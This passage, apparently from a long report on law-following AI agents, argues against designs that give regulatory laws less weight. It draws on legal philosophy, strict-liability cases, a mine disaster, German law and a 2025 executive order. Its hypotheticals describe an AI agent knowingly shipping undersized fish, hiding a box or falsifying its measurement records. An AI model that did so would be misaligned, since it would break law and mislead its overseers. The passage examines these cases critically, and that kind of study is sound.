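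The idea that merely prohibited acts trouble the conscience less is much older than AI. Blackstone argued in his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Law of England* that conscience requires people to respect legal rights and avoid acts that are wrong in themselves. For laws that forbid otherwise morally neutral acts, he thought it required only that an offender accept the penalty. People could "either abstain from this, or submit to such a penalty", and in his view both options left the conscience clear. His examples include killing a hare without being qualified to hunt, possessing a partridge in August and practising a trade without having served an apprenticeship. He held this view because England had a multitude of penal laws, and he thought it would be wicked to make every one of them a snare for the conscience.

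This is probably the best historical support for authority weighting, but Blackstone limited it severely. The choice exists only if the act is wholly indifferent and the penalty adequately compensates for the inconvenience it causes. If disobedience involves any public mischief or private injury, it also offends against conscience. Size limits generally exist so that fish can breed before anyone catches them, so shipping undersized fish is probably a public mischief, and polluting a river certainly is. On Blackstone's terms, the discount would apply to far fewer laws than most people would call regulatory.

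Catholic theologians had already developed a similar theory. They called a law *purely penal* if it binds people only to its penalty, and the article *Purely Penal Law* credits the concept to Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit of the early seventeenth century. According to *Natural Law's Modern Cousin Germain* (2011), a series of blog posts on natural law, the legislator of such a law does not absolutely prohibit an act, but lets people choose between abstaining from it and paying the penalty if someone proves the violation against them.

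John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, rejects this theory. *Natural Law's Modern Cousin Germain* reports that he traces it to a tendency to place will above reason in personal decisions and in lawmaking. On that view, a law binds because the legislator wills it to, so the legislator can also will a law that does not bind. For Finnis, the legislator's decision creates the duty, but the duty binds because the rule serves the common good. The size limit serves the common good only if boats and wholesalers leave small fish alone, and paying a fine does not replace the fish. A legislature willing to sell permission could charge a fee instead.

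Finnis's objection seems right about most regulation, though it gives less support to a rule that serves no common good. Blackstone's choice between obeying and accepting the penalty also fits an AI agent badly. The agent cannot submit to a penalty, so it would be making the choice for the wholesaler, who would pay. And because the theory requires offenders to accept the penalty, it would not permit the agent to hide the box or alter its record of the measurements.

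### How a prohibition can make an act wrong

Modern writers on these offences mostly ask how they fit the traditional view that only wrongful conduct should be a crime. Their answers are useful to AI designers because they also explain why anyone might be obliged to follow a permit rule.

Stuart Green's 1997 article on regulatory offences and their moral content takes its title from the supposed crime of tearing the tag off a mattress. The rule applies to sellers, and consumers may remove the tag. Green argued that regulatory offences often have more moral content than their critics notice, because breaking a rule can also be, for example, a way of cheating. A seller who removes the tag may be keeping information from the buyer and gaining an advantage over sellers who comply.

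Husak's concern is overcriminalisation, the use of criminal law for problems the state could handle better in other ways. He holds that conduct must be wrong before the state may make it a crime, and he doubts that many regulatory offences meet this test. But he objects to the criminal law in particular, and says that critics of overcriminalisation should not be taken to object to the regulatory state generally. This limits how far his argument supports authority weighting. A legislature that followed his advice might replace a conviction for shipping undersized fish with a civil penalty, but the size limit and the reasons for following it would remain.

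Duff, in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*, reconciles these offences with the requirement of wrongness by putting regulation before criminal law. The state first makes a rule, such as a tax regulation. If the rule serves some aspect of the common good, and citizens can properly be expected to accept its burden, then breaking it is wrong as a breach of civic duty. Only then may the state make the breach a crime. Duff borrows the philosopher Victor Tadros's example of carrying knives in public. Carrying one may be innocent until the community prohibits it for public safety, but after that people ought not to do it. Duff accepts that the distinction is not always sharp, and he quotes Jeremy Bentham's jibe that it, "being in Latin, has no sort of occasion to have any meaning", but he insists that it can be drawn tolerably clearly.

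The size limit shows how a rule can do this by solving a coordination problem. Each crew gains a little by landing small fish, but the stock may collapse if they all do it. Nobody could work out from morality alone whether the limit should be 38 or 40 centimetres. Once the agency has chosen 40, a crew that lands 39-centimetre fish is taking advantage of the crews that threw theirs back. Youngjae Lee bases this kind of duty on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should support just institutions that apply to them. He applies the idea case by case because he finds a duty to obey every law in every situation implausible.

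Other rules guard against risks that the people bound by them are poorly placed to judge. Youngjae Lee describes a professor working on military drones who shares technical data with graduate students from China and Iran, in breach of American export controls. The professor trusts his students, perhaps rightly, but he is unlikely to know more than the government about threats to national security. Lee thinks people should feel justified in breaking such laws only when they are nearly certain the government is wrong about the risk.

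A rule may also exist to reassure others. In *Mala Prohibita, the Wrongfulness Constraint, and the Problem of Overcriminalization* (2022), Youngjae Lee considers a driver who has carefully checked that his car is safe but has skipped the official inspection. His fair share may include displaying proof to others that the car is safe, as well as making sure that it is. The same argument applies to Rhea, the chemist without a permit, because her neighbours cannot see her skill.

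### Adding wrongs instead of discounting laws

Sorting whole offences may be a mistake. Green (2015), in *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum*, argues that every real offence is partly wrong in itself and partly wrong because prohibited, in proportions such as 80 to 20 or 20 to 80. A designer might be tempted to turn these proportions into authority weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

A formula from Youngjae Lee shows why that would be a mistake. He writes an offender's total culpability as

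*C*ₜ = *C*ₐ + *C*_d

where *C*ₐ is the culpability for the act itself and *C*_d is the culpability for disobeying the law. Two drivers knowingly exceed the speed limit. One knows that he is driving dangerously, while the other reasonably believes that he is driving safely. The dangerous driver has both kinds of culpability, and the safe one has almost only the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disobedience counts for 10 in both fish cases and the deceit in the false label adds 90, so the fraud totals 100 and the undersized shipment 10. The two laws have the same claim to obedience, and the whole difference comes from the deceit. A designer who gave the size limit a weight of 0.1 because of the tenfold difference would wrongly treat the deceit as a difference in the laws' claims to obedience. Lee's formula is about deserved punishment, not how an AI agent should act, but it fits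 more naturally with a design that weights all laws equally and counts the wrong in the act separately than with one that discounts some laws.

Disobedience does not always carry the same weight, though. Youngjae Lee thinks *C*_d can approach zero if a law does not serve the common good or if the process that produced it lacks credibility. He also thinks widespread disobedience can weaken the duty to obey. If almost everyone in a country evades tax, a person who pays in full is doing more than a fair share. Even then, a government may legitimately try to end the practice, and Lee gives the American ban on bribing foreign officials as a possible example.

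A sound rule can also have indefensible applications. The Federalist Society's *Morally Innocent, Legally Guilty* describes the conviction of the racing driver Bobby Unser over a snowmobile that he abandoned in a federal wilderness area while seeking shelter to save his life. The ban on snowmobiles in wilderness areas may be sensible, but it gave him little moral reason to comply at that moment. Green points out in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?* that legislators decide whether a type of conduct should be a crime in the usual case, whereas prosecutors, judges and juries deal with the particular person who did it.

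Perhaps an agent should therefore look for empty applications instead of discounting whole classes of law, but such applications also occur outside regulation. Youngjae Lee discusses Judy Norman, who killed her husband after years of abuse. A court convicted her because the danger was not imminent enough for self-defence, although the killing appears to have been necessary to save her own life. Hardly anyone would conclude that an AI agent should decide for itself when the law of homicide does not apply. A designer who lets it make that judgement about permits needs a reason that does not extend to homicide. The usual reason is that less is at stake, but this does not show that permit rules have less authority.

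### Why courts punish without full fault

Courts that have upheld liability without fault have seldom done so because they thought the rules unimportant. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, the case of the president of the drug-repackaging company, the Supreme Court acknowledged that the law could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong. But it said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those who could at least find out about the conditions of the trade rather than on members of the public, who were helpless to protect themselves.

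*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it. A few months later they returned and found signs of rodents again. Park said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $50 on each of five counts. It held that executives in his position have a duty to look for violations and prevent them, although an officer who was powerless to prevent one would have a defence.

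Larkin (2010) makes the usual complaint that strict liability ignores blameworthiness, but that doesn't weaken the case for the rules themselves, such as a requirement to keep rats out of a warehouse. Fines are low and stigma is mild in such cases partly because the state can convict defendants without proving fault. An AI designer who treats light penalties as a sign that the rule matters little is therefore mistaken.

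Canadian law has a compromise that a two-class sorting test would miss. In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), a city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and the contractor's site polluted nearby waters. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised a category between offences that require a guilty mind and offences that allow no excuse. For offences in this category, the prosecution need only prove the prohibited act, but defendants can escape liability by proving that they took all reasonable care. The Court doubted that removing this defence would make anyone more careful, since people who already take every reasonable precaution have little reason to take more. Confusingly, it called the middle category "strict liability" and kept "absolute liability" for offences with no such defence.

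Most Canadian regulatory offences belong to the middle category unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. If the size limit belonged there too, a wholesaler would probably have a defence if its agent had measured the fish properly but been misled by a faulty gauge. It would probably have no defence if the agent had shipped an unmeasured box from an unreliable boat, and certainly none if the agent had known the fish were too short. The defence makes regulatory liability much less harsh without giving the rule any less weight.

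### A disaster that followed routine violations

Low stigma can also make a breach look harmless. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration concluded that a small methane ignition became a massive explosion because the company had let coal dust build up. Safety rules required the company to clear the dust and cover what remained with crushed stone to keep it from burning. The cutting machine where the fire started also had worn bits and defective water sprays.

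These are housekeeping rules. Few people would call someone a criminal for falling behind with the crushed stone, and on almost any shift the lapse would make no difference. After the explosion, the agency issued 369 citations and orders. In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of the parent company, Massey Energy, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The jury acquitted him of felony charges over false statements about the company's safety record, which carried much longer maximum sentences.

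Some of the conduct at the mine was dishonest under any theory, not just a low-stigma breach. Investigators also found that managers had kept hazards out of the official record book and warned crews when inspectors arrived. The trial was about the company's practices, and prosecutors did not have to prove that those practices had caused the explosion. We also can't tell from one disaster how often regulatory breaches are dangerous.

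But it also exposes a weakness in the advice to discount a rule's authority and count the harm separately. An agent scheduling work at such a mine would have estimated, correctly, that skipping the dusting on one shift was very unlikely to hurt anyone. It could have made the same estimate every day for months while the dust built up. A fixed rule about dust stops whoever wants to keep production going from relying on that estimate, and discounting the rule partly lets them rely on it again.

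### What a usable test would have to do

Since one statute can contain felonies, misdemeanours and civil penalties, a sorting test would have to classify individual provisions. It would also need a reason for giving some of them less weight other than low harm, missing fault or mild stigma. The most promising basis is Duff's conditions, under which a rule deserves less weight if it serves no part of the common good or imposes a burden that people should not have to accept. Youngjae Lee would add rules made by a process that lacks credibility. But these conditions identify bad laws, and whether a law is bad does not depend on whether it requires a guilty mind, so a test built on them would not give less weight to regulation as such.

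For the test to work, different people applying it would usually have to reach the same answer. The appeals courts' disagreement over moral turpitude casts doubt on this, as does Youngjae Lee's 2022 argument that it is often hard to show that breaking a merely prohibitory rule is *not* wrongful, because so many defences of such rules are available. There are also too many rules to sort by hand. Husak reports estimates of between 10,000 and 300,000 American penal regulations, and the legal groups that have studied the matter are not confident of any figure.

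Of the six offences in the table, only selling tilapia as snapper and shipping undersized fish have a reasonably clear class, and the second would leave its class if protecting the fish stock makes the shipment a public mischief. The other four are unclassified, or change class with the facts or the charge. Six hand-picked offences cannot reliably show how common unclassified laws are, but a designer should expect many. The sensible default is to give them full weight, because wrongly discounting a safety rule can do far more harm than wrongly holding a box of fish. With that default, an authority-weighted agent would treat most laws exactly as an agent that weights all laws equally does, and would discount only a short list of rules that someone had found specific reasons to distrust.

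## Who may decide that a law counts for less

Even if an authority-weighted agent discounts only a short list of distrusted rules, someone must write the list. That could be the company that trains the agent, the wholesaler that deploys it, or a panel of citizens. The developer could also copy a ranking that public bodies have already made, such as the one implied by maximum penalties. Some of these candidates would judge laws better than others, but they differ mainly in whether anyone has authorised them to do so.

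### The democratic argument for uniform deference

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Selfishness and ignorance explain only part of the disagreement. Thoughtful people arguing in good faith still differ over, for example, how to share a fishery between today's crews and tomorrow's. Waldron defends majority voting because counting each person's view equally respects everyone, including the losers, who can still think the result is wrong and campaign to change it. His defense does not rely on majorities usually being right.

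The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. Everyone's judgement about justice is fallible and tends to favour their own interests and experience, so everyone has reason to fear living under somebody else's judgement alone. People can recognise an equal say in making the laws as equal treatment even while they disagree about nearly everything else. In his view, someone who sets a democratic law aside because they disagree with it wrongs their fellow citizens, because they give their own judgement more authority than other people's and so treat those people as inferiors.

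Applied to an AI agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. People disagree about which conduct is wrong, and about how wrong it is.
2. They need common rules anyway, and a democratic legislature makes them by a procedure that gives each person an equal say.
3. A developer that gives some of those laws less weight on moral grounds reopens the disagreement and settles it by its own judgement.
4. The developer has no more right to do this than any other citizen, and its choice affects everyone who uses its agents or deals with them.

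O'Keefe and colleagues make much the same case when they compare aligning AI to law with aligning it to values a developer picks. Their example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Critics blamed the politics of Google's employees. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is reasonable to worry about who puts controversial values into AI systems, whatever the values are. They argue that in a republic, law is more legitimate than any other single source of values, because a new law needs approval from several bodies with different electorates and independent courts can review it.

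They also list some practical advantages of law over ethics. People largely agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and there is an established way to settle disputes. Authority weights have none of these advantages. Anyone can look up the legal minimum length of a fish, but no statute gives an authority weight of 0.2. If a rival wholesaler thinks the weight should be 0.6, no court can settle the dispute.

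A developer can still have values of its own. O'Keefe and his co-authors do not want law to be the only constraint on AI agents, nor do they object to agents that reason morally. A company can have its agent turn down lawful but unpleasant work, as a print shop can turn down a job. Such refusals leave every prohibition in place, whereas giving a law less weight lets the agent do something the legislature has forbidden.

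Kolt and colleagues are more concerned with what selective obedience would do to the law itself. They warn that AI systems designed to choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its "universal and equal application" and in time erode the rule of law. They offer no case in which this has happened, but a hypothetical shows how equal application could be lost. Suppose two wholesalers on the same quay buy agents from different developers, and one agent gives the size limit a weight of 0.2 while the other gives it a weight of 1. In practice, the limit would be looser for the firm with the first agent, which would then have more fish to sell.

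Still, the democratic argument does not fully justify giving every law equal weight. It explains why nobody should overrule the legislature, but legislators may never have meant all their laws to count equally. They gave fraud a much longer maximum sentence than most licensing offences, and a designer could reasonably say that deferring to them means copying their ranking.

The argument can also count against people who use it. O'Keefe and his co-authors suspect that obeying literally every law would be too burdensome, and the obvious remedy is to leave minor laws off the agent's list. But leaving a law off the list gives it a weight of zero. A developer that drops the size limit because it seems trivial has discounted it more than a rival that gives it a weight of 0.2, and has just as little authority to do so. To be consistent, the developer would have to shorten the list on grounds that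 do not rank laws morally, such as whether the agent's work ever falls under them, or accept slightly more legal risk for every law.

### Whether anyone has to obey every law

Many philosophers doubt that citizens have a general duty to obey the law. M.B.E. Smith argued in *Is There a Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?* (1973) that even citizens of a good government have no such duty, not even one that other reasons can outweigh. He found that none of the usual grounds for the duty, such as gratitude for what the state provides, fair play towards others who obey, consent, and the bad consequences of disobedience, covers every law. He added that any such duty would be trivial, because breaking a law is not seriously wrong when nothing else is at stake, and murder is not much worse for being illegal.

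Smith's argument gives only limited support to authority weighting, because it lowers the authority of all laws alike, including the law against fraud. Fraud is still worse than shipping undersized fish, but only because it involves deceit. An agent built on Smith's view would pay little attention to legality and look mainly at the act itself. That is close to what O'Keefe et al. call value alignment, and it provides no reason to give the law against fraud a weight of 1 and the size limit a weight of 0.2.

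Joseph Raz also denied a general obligation to obey the law, even in a just society, in *The Authority of Law* (1979). His later book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is more useful to a designer because it gives a test for distinguishing between laws. Under this test, a government normally has authority over a person on some matter if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Authority therefore varies with the person and the subject. For example, Raz writes that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs.

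Rhea, the chemist who disposes of waste safely without a permit, would like Raz's test, but it does not rank regulation below crime. Most people would refrain from fraud without a law against it, so that law improves their conduct only slightly. The size limit solves a coordination problem, so even a marine biologist does better by using the same limit as every other boat. The size limit may well have more authority by this test than the law against fraud. Raz also held that a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of adding one more to weigh against them. On that view the natural values for *w* are 1 and 0, and it is hard to say what 0.2 would mean.

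The pharmacologist example does raise a difficulty for very capable agents, because an agent that knew more about drug safety than the regulator might fall outside the regulator's authority on that subject. But this reasoning applies only to rules that exist to supply knowledge, not to those that coordinate people or reassure neighbours. An agent also knows only what its operator shows it about the particular drug or box.

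Even if a citizen is free to ignore a pointless rule, a mass-produced agent may not be. The citizen decides one case, usually knows the local facts and takes the blame. A developer that sets a law's weight decides for every copy of the agent, in places the developer will never see, and a customer pays the fine. That is closer to legislating than to following one's conscience. As O'Keefe and colleagues write in their report on the 2025 workshop, anyone who chooses how an agent interprets law is asking the public to be comfortable with the "automatic, large-scale execution" of that choice.

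The 2025 article raises a similar concern about judges. If one district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, that judge's peculiarities and mistakes would do far more damage than they do now. The article therefore suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. A developer's policy team would have the same reach as that one judge, but its members would not have been appointed to judicial office.

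This reply is persuasive but not conclusive. Someone who thinks an act is permissible for each person may not see why it becomes wrong when software does it a million times, at least if the harms do not add up, though with fish they do. Raz also thought that people in a decent state may reasonably respect its law, though they need not. So a developer can build that respect into an agent without claiming that everyone owes it.

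### Rules that agencies write

The legitimacy argument relies heavily on Congress. To show that laws reflect wide agreement, O'Keefe and his co-authors quote Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), which describes how hard the framers of the U.S. Constitution made it to pass a law. Gorsuch was objecting that Congress had let the attorney general decide how a sex-offender registration statute would apply to people convicted before it passed. He thought Congress should have decided that itself. Many regulatory crimes depend on similar delegation, so the passage supports the authority of statutes but counts somewhat against that of agency rules. O'Keefe and his co-authors nonetheless include regulations among the authoritative sources of law.

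Agency rules have some democratic authority because an elected legislature chose to delegate the power to make them and can take it back. An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and give reasons for the final version. Courts can strike the rule down if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute. Kolt and colleagues cite public comment and reason-giving among the things that make lawmaking accountable. In practice, few members of the public comment on rules such as those on the length of fish, and trade associations comment the most. An agency rule probably has a weaker democratic claim than a statute that legislators debated in detail.

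But the design choice depends on how the agency compares with whoever would discount its rule. As Kolt and colleagues point out, AI companies mostly write their own alignment policies, often opaquely and with too little public input or scrutiny. A fisheries agency that held one poorly attended hearing has consulted the public more than a developer that held none. Researchers have already drawn AI safety principles from public deliberation, so the developer could ask a representative panel to set the weights, which would be better than asking its own staff. But the panel would still be advising a company, and voters would not have given the panel the power to amend fisheries law.

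### Laws that no agent should follow

Kolt and colleagues do not favour unlimited obedience either. They say a robustly aligned AI system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they are less certain about other cases, such as tax laws that mainly harm a minority too weak to change them through politics. They also regard people's ability to resist the law as a useful feature of the law, and think AI systems that never resisted might create even harder problems.

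A supporter of authority weighting can ask opponents why, if a developer may decide that a slavery law has no weight, it may not also decide that a permit rule has a weight of 0.2.

Unlike size limits on fish, laws that support atrocities usually authorise or command wrongdoing, and an agent can often decline to take part without doing anything illegal. The U.S. Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was an exception. It made helping an enslaved person escape a crime and commanded citizens to assist in captures, so a decent agent would have had to break it. But an agent that ships undersized fish is breaking a rule that wrongs nobody in order to make a sale, rather than refusing to take part in a wrong.

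Christiano's theory also includes a principled exception to democratic authority. He bases that authority on treating people as equals, so it ends when a legislature uses it to deny some people equal standing, for example by enslaving them or taking away their votes. A size limit does not deny anyone equal standing. The exception applies to particular laws, whatever their penalty and whether or not they require fault, and removes their authority entirely, so it cannot justify giving moderately less weight to regulation as a class.

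Someone still has to judge when a law is that bad. Kolt and colleagues suggest using the universal human rights in international law, which would at least tie the judgement to texts that governments have agreed to. The democratic argument also gives little support for uniform deference in countries that are not democracies. In the draft of their article, O'Keefe and colleagues asked how to keep authoritarian governments from using law-following AI for repression. They observed that it promotes the rule of law in a republic but may promote "rule by law" in an autocracy. The published research agenda omits the question, but it remains open. A developer that sells the same agent in democracies and autocracies needs some other justification for uniform deference in the autocracies.

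### Weights taken from penalties

A developer without the standing to rank laws could copy a ranking from public bodies that have it. This official grading of offences appears in penalties, offence classes or published enforcement policy. Its appeal is that elected legislators set the maximum penalties, anyone can look them up, and two developers that used the same table would reach the same weights. The two wholesalers on the quay would then face the same limit.

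U.S. federal law classifies crimes by their maximum prison sentence, from Class A felonies, which can bring life imprisonment or death, to infractions, which bring five days or less. The table shows the classes of some offences like those already discussed.

| Federal offence | Longest sentence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud, such as emailing a false invoice for tilapia | 20 years | C felony |
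| Wilful insider trading | 20 years | C felony |
| Knowingly disposing of hazardous waste without a permit | 5 years | D felony |
| Knowingly selling over $350 of illegally caught fish | 5 years | D felony |
| Conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards | 1 year | A misdemeanour |
| Shipping adulterated food or medicine, first offence without fraud | 1 year | A misdemeanour |

These classes would not give authority weighting the results its supporters want. Rhea's harmless disposal of waste ranks above the mine safety offence that a jury convicted coal executive Don Blankenship of. The size limit is invented, but the fish offence in the table comes from the Lacey Act, a federal statute on wildlife trafficking, and puts someone who knowingly sells illegal fish in the same class as Rhea.

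Converting prison sentences into weights makes the problem worse. If a 20-year sentence has a weight of 1, a one-year sentence has a weight of 0.05. With a legal-risk threshold of 5%, the limit for the mine safety offence becomes 5% divided by 0.05, or 100%, so the agent refuses only when it is certain of a violation. Civil violations carry no prison sentence, so their weight would be zero.

What an offender does next can also quickly change the class of an offence. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), an inspector had found undersized grouper on a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico, which was only a civil violation. The captain, John Yates, then had his crew throw the fish overboard, and prosecutors charged him under an evidence-destruction statute with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Supreme Court overturned that conviction because it held that fish were not a "tangible object" under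 the statute, but a second conviction for disposing of the fish stood. The same statute also covers falsified records. If an agent treated undersized fish as a minor civil matter and then falsified its measurements, it could move its operator from the lowest class of offence nearly to the highest.

When legislators choose a maximum sentence, they consider harm and blame, but they may also raise the penalty because offenders are hard to catch, or after a scandal. They set the maximum to limit what a judge may impose, not to estimate how firmly people should obey the law.

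### Discretion over regulatory offences in Germany

German law separates regulatory offences from crimes more clearly than American law does. The Act on Regulatory Offences (OWiG) covers breaches that lead to an administrative fine instead of a criminal conviction. Section 152 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors to act on all prosecutable crimes when there are sufficient factual indications, unless a statute provides otherwise. Section 47 of the OWiG leaves the pursuit of regulatory offences to the authority's dutiful discretion and allows it to drop a case. This may be the best official precedent for authority weighting, because the legislature itself allowed officials to be more lenient with regulatory offences as a class.

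But section 47 gives the discretion to the authority, not the wholesaler, and the authority must use it for proper reasons. Under section 17 of the same Act, the fine should exceed the economic benefit the offender gained, even if the authority has to go above the normal maximum. The weighted cost rule treats the size limit as a charge on the shipment, and German legislators evidently wrote section 17 to keep that sort of calculation from being profitable.

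The German line also doesn't match the distinctions that authority weighting relies on. Regulatory offences in Germany generally require fault, either intent or, where the law specifically provides for it, negligence. They are also not always minor. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig used the Act to fine Volkswagen €1 billion over diesel emissions, of which €995 million was meant to remove the company's economic gain. The contrast in enforcement is weaker than the two sections suggest, because other parts of the code let prosecutors drop minor criminal cases.

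### Executive Order 14294 and the agencies' lists

The nearest American equivalent, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14294* (May 2025), is much newer. It made it federal policy that criminal enforcement of federal regulations carrying criminal penalties is "disfavored". President Trump complained that nobody knew how many such offences there were and that the system let the executive branch write the law as well as execute it. He gave agencies a year to publish lists of their offences, with the penalties and required mental state for each, and strongly discouraged criminal enforcement of any offence not listed. For strict-liability offences, he told agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead.

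The lists began to appear in spring 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) found 62 offences among its own regulations and explained that it mostly enforces crimes enacted by Congress. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found 26 provisions. *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, reports dozens at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Environmental Protection Agency arranged its list by statute, according to *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), by the law firm Liskow.

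A developer could load these lists into an agent fairly easily, but they would make poor weights. *New Executive Order Offers Promising Solutions on Regulatory Overcriminalization*, from the think tank R Street, cites estimates of 300,000 to 400,000 regulatory crimes across the federal code. The lists cover only a few agencies and may count broad provisions as single entries, so the figures are not directly comparable. But an offence may be missing for reasons unrelated to its importance. The Department of Justice told its staff to give priority to offences it had enforced, had threatened to enforce or meant to enforce, which would tend to leave out dormant ones. The lists also don't always help with sorting offences by fault. HHS's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses*, a public summary, says that for some of its offences the required intent "is not clearly defined at all".

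The order's reasons for leniency fit a weighted agent even less well. It was meant to protect people who break a regulation they had no reason to know about. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know what a regulation requires, choose not to comply, and thereby cause or risk substantial public harm. Agencies deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors should consider the harm, the offender's potential gain, any specialised knowledge and any awareness that the conduct was unlawful. Liskow's *EPA and Other Agencies Publish Guidance on Referrals* describes the resulting agency policies as an effort to spare unintentional mistakes and pursue reckless, intentional and serious breaches.

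An agent that measures the fish and ships them anyway breaks the rule knowingly, and its log would record the rule, the violation, the profit and the decision to go ahead. Of the four factors, only the harm might help the wholesaler, since it could be small.

The order also exempts immigration, national security and defence. The professor in Youngjae Lee's example, who shares drone data with his students in breach of export controls, would probably not benefit from it, although his offence is as regulatory as any other. An administration can reasonably have such priorities, but they are not judgments about which regulations people ought to obey.

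### From lighter enforcement to lighter obedience

Permission for officials to enforce a rule less is not permission for the people subject to it to obey it less, though any design that takes weights from enforcement policy assumes it is. Meir Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, explains the mistake by distinguishing conduct rules, which govern how the public behaves, from decision rules, which govern how officials treat people who have misbehaved. He imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms. Lawmakers could then tell the public never to commit a crime under threat, while telling judges to excuse people who did. If the public overheard the instruction to judges, some would give in to threats too easily.

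Real legal systems keep the two messages only partly separate, and they manage that mostly because few people read enforcement manuals. An AI agent can read all of them. If it uses them to guide its own conduct, it treats advice to prosecutors as permission that no official gave to wholesalers.

Officials often choose not to enforce a law fully for reasons unrelated to whether people should comply. They may have few inspectors, find that a warning works as well as a trial, or think a criminal record too harsh for a first mistake. A fisheries agency with three inspectors may announce that it will concentrate on large catches. It still wants small boats to throw back undersized fish, and it can leave those boats unchecked only if most of them comply.

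The inference has some force in one kind of case. O'Keefe and his co-authors quote the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who noted that officials sometimes adopt simple rules that neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect to see enforced "in their full scope". Suppose the records show that nobody ever meant the size limit to apply to a fish one millimetre short, and that inspectors have always let such fish through. These facts are evidence about what the rule means, so they should affect *p*, the probability that the shipment is illegal, but not *w*.

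Legal excuses work in a similar way. Kolt and colleagues mention the defence of necessity, which can justify a minor breach in an emergency. Because the defence is part of the law, an agent that gives every law full weight can still rely on it. The fisheries agency can also let a wholesaler ship undersized fish by granting an exemption where the statute allows one, and agents of either design would then ship the box.

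### Whether an executive order can lower the weight of a statute

An American president cannot amend or repeal a statute by executive order, and the Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The final section of Executive Order 14294 reflects these limits. It preserves the authority that statutes give to agencies, requires agencies to carry out the order consistently with applicable law, and creates no right enforceable against the government. A wholesaler charged over a shipment therefore could not demand that a court dismiss the case because the president disfavours such prosecutions.

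The policy may also change while the wholesaler can still be prosecuted. The general time limit for federal prosecutions is five years, longer than a presidential term. In 2013, for example, the Department of Justice advised prosecutors to leave most state-licensed marijuana businesses alone, and in 2018 it withdrew the advice. An agent that took its weights from the department would have given the federal drug statute less weight in 2013 and more again in 2018, though Congress had not changed the prohibition.

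The order could lawfully lead to some rules becoming less strict, because it tells agencies to find out whether their statutes allow them to adopt a default mental-state requirement. If the fisheries agency had that power and used it through proper rulemaking, a strict-liability offence could become one that requires knowledge. An agent with uniform deference would then ship the unmeasured box. This works only where the agency controls the offence. PolicyRisk (2026), a service that summarises regulations, reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission regards its criminal penalties as coming from statutes, not its own regulations. If so, the commission can do little by itself to soften them.

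A developer that let the order lower the weights it assigns to laws anyway would give the president some control over how far private agents obey Congress. This would be odd for law-following AI, whose supporters worry most about governments that escape legal limits.

### Crime lists in AI statutes

Legislators have also written short lists of crimes into laws about AI. Kolt and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most advanced models and refer to a model engaging in conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human committed it. California's list expressly includes theft by false pretence, which could describe selling tilapia as red snapper. A designer might take such a list as the official core of the criminal law and feel free to give the rest less weight.

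The lists serve another purpose. In SB 53, the crimes are part of the definition of a catastrophic risk, which large developers must assess and plan for. The definition covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so one false fish label falls far short. The list also omits arson and kidnapping, which does not show that California's legislators want AI agents to take those crimes lightly.

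New York's legislators made a distinction much closer to the one in authority weighting. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 referred to crimes in the state's penal law that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. So legislators can single out fault-based crimes, but here they did it to describe the disasters that developers must guard against, and gave no permission to break other laws.

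These lists are still useful for a design that absolutely bars certain crimes, since they give the developer a reason other than its own opinion for choosing which crimes to bar. But they don't justify giving less weight to laws against the crimes they leave out.

### A place for official grading

Penalty classes are better evidence of *s*, how much the designer makes a violation count against an action, than of *w*. They give a rough idea of how bad legislators think an offence is, and a designer could use them to decide which doubts an agent should refer to a human first, or which of two conflicting laws it should follow. The designer must still avoid setting *s* equal to the expected fine, which would produce a henchman, and will sometimes need to treat an offence as more serious than its penalty class suggests, as the mine safety offence shows.

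Legislators could go further and set the weights themselves. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect that AI agents will need new laws, and raise the possibility of a separate criminal code for agents. Such a code could state how much doubt an agent may tolerate under each kind of rule, or which minor rules it may break and when. The weights would then be enacted law, and an agent that defers equally to all enacted law would have to apply them.

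## What happens when many AI agents discount the same rule

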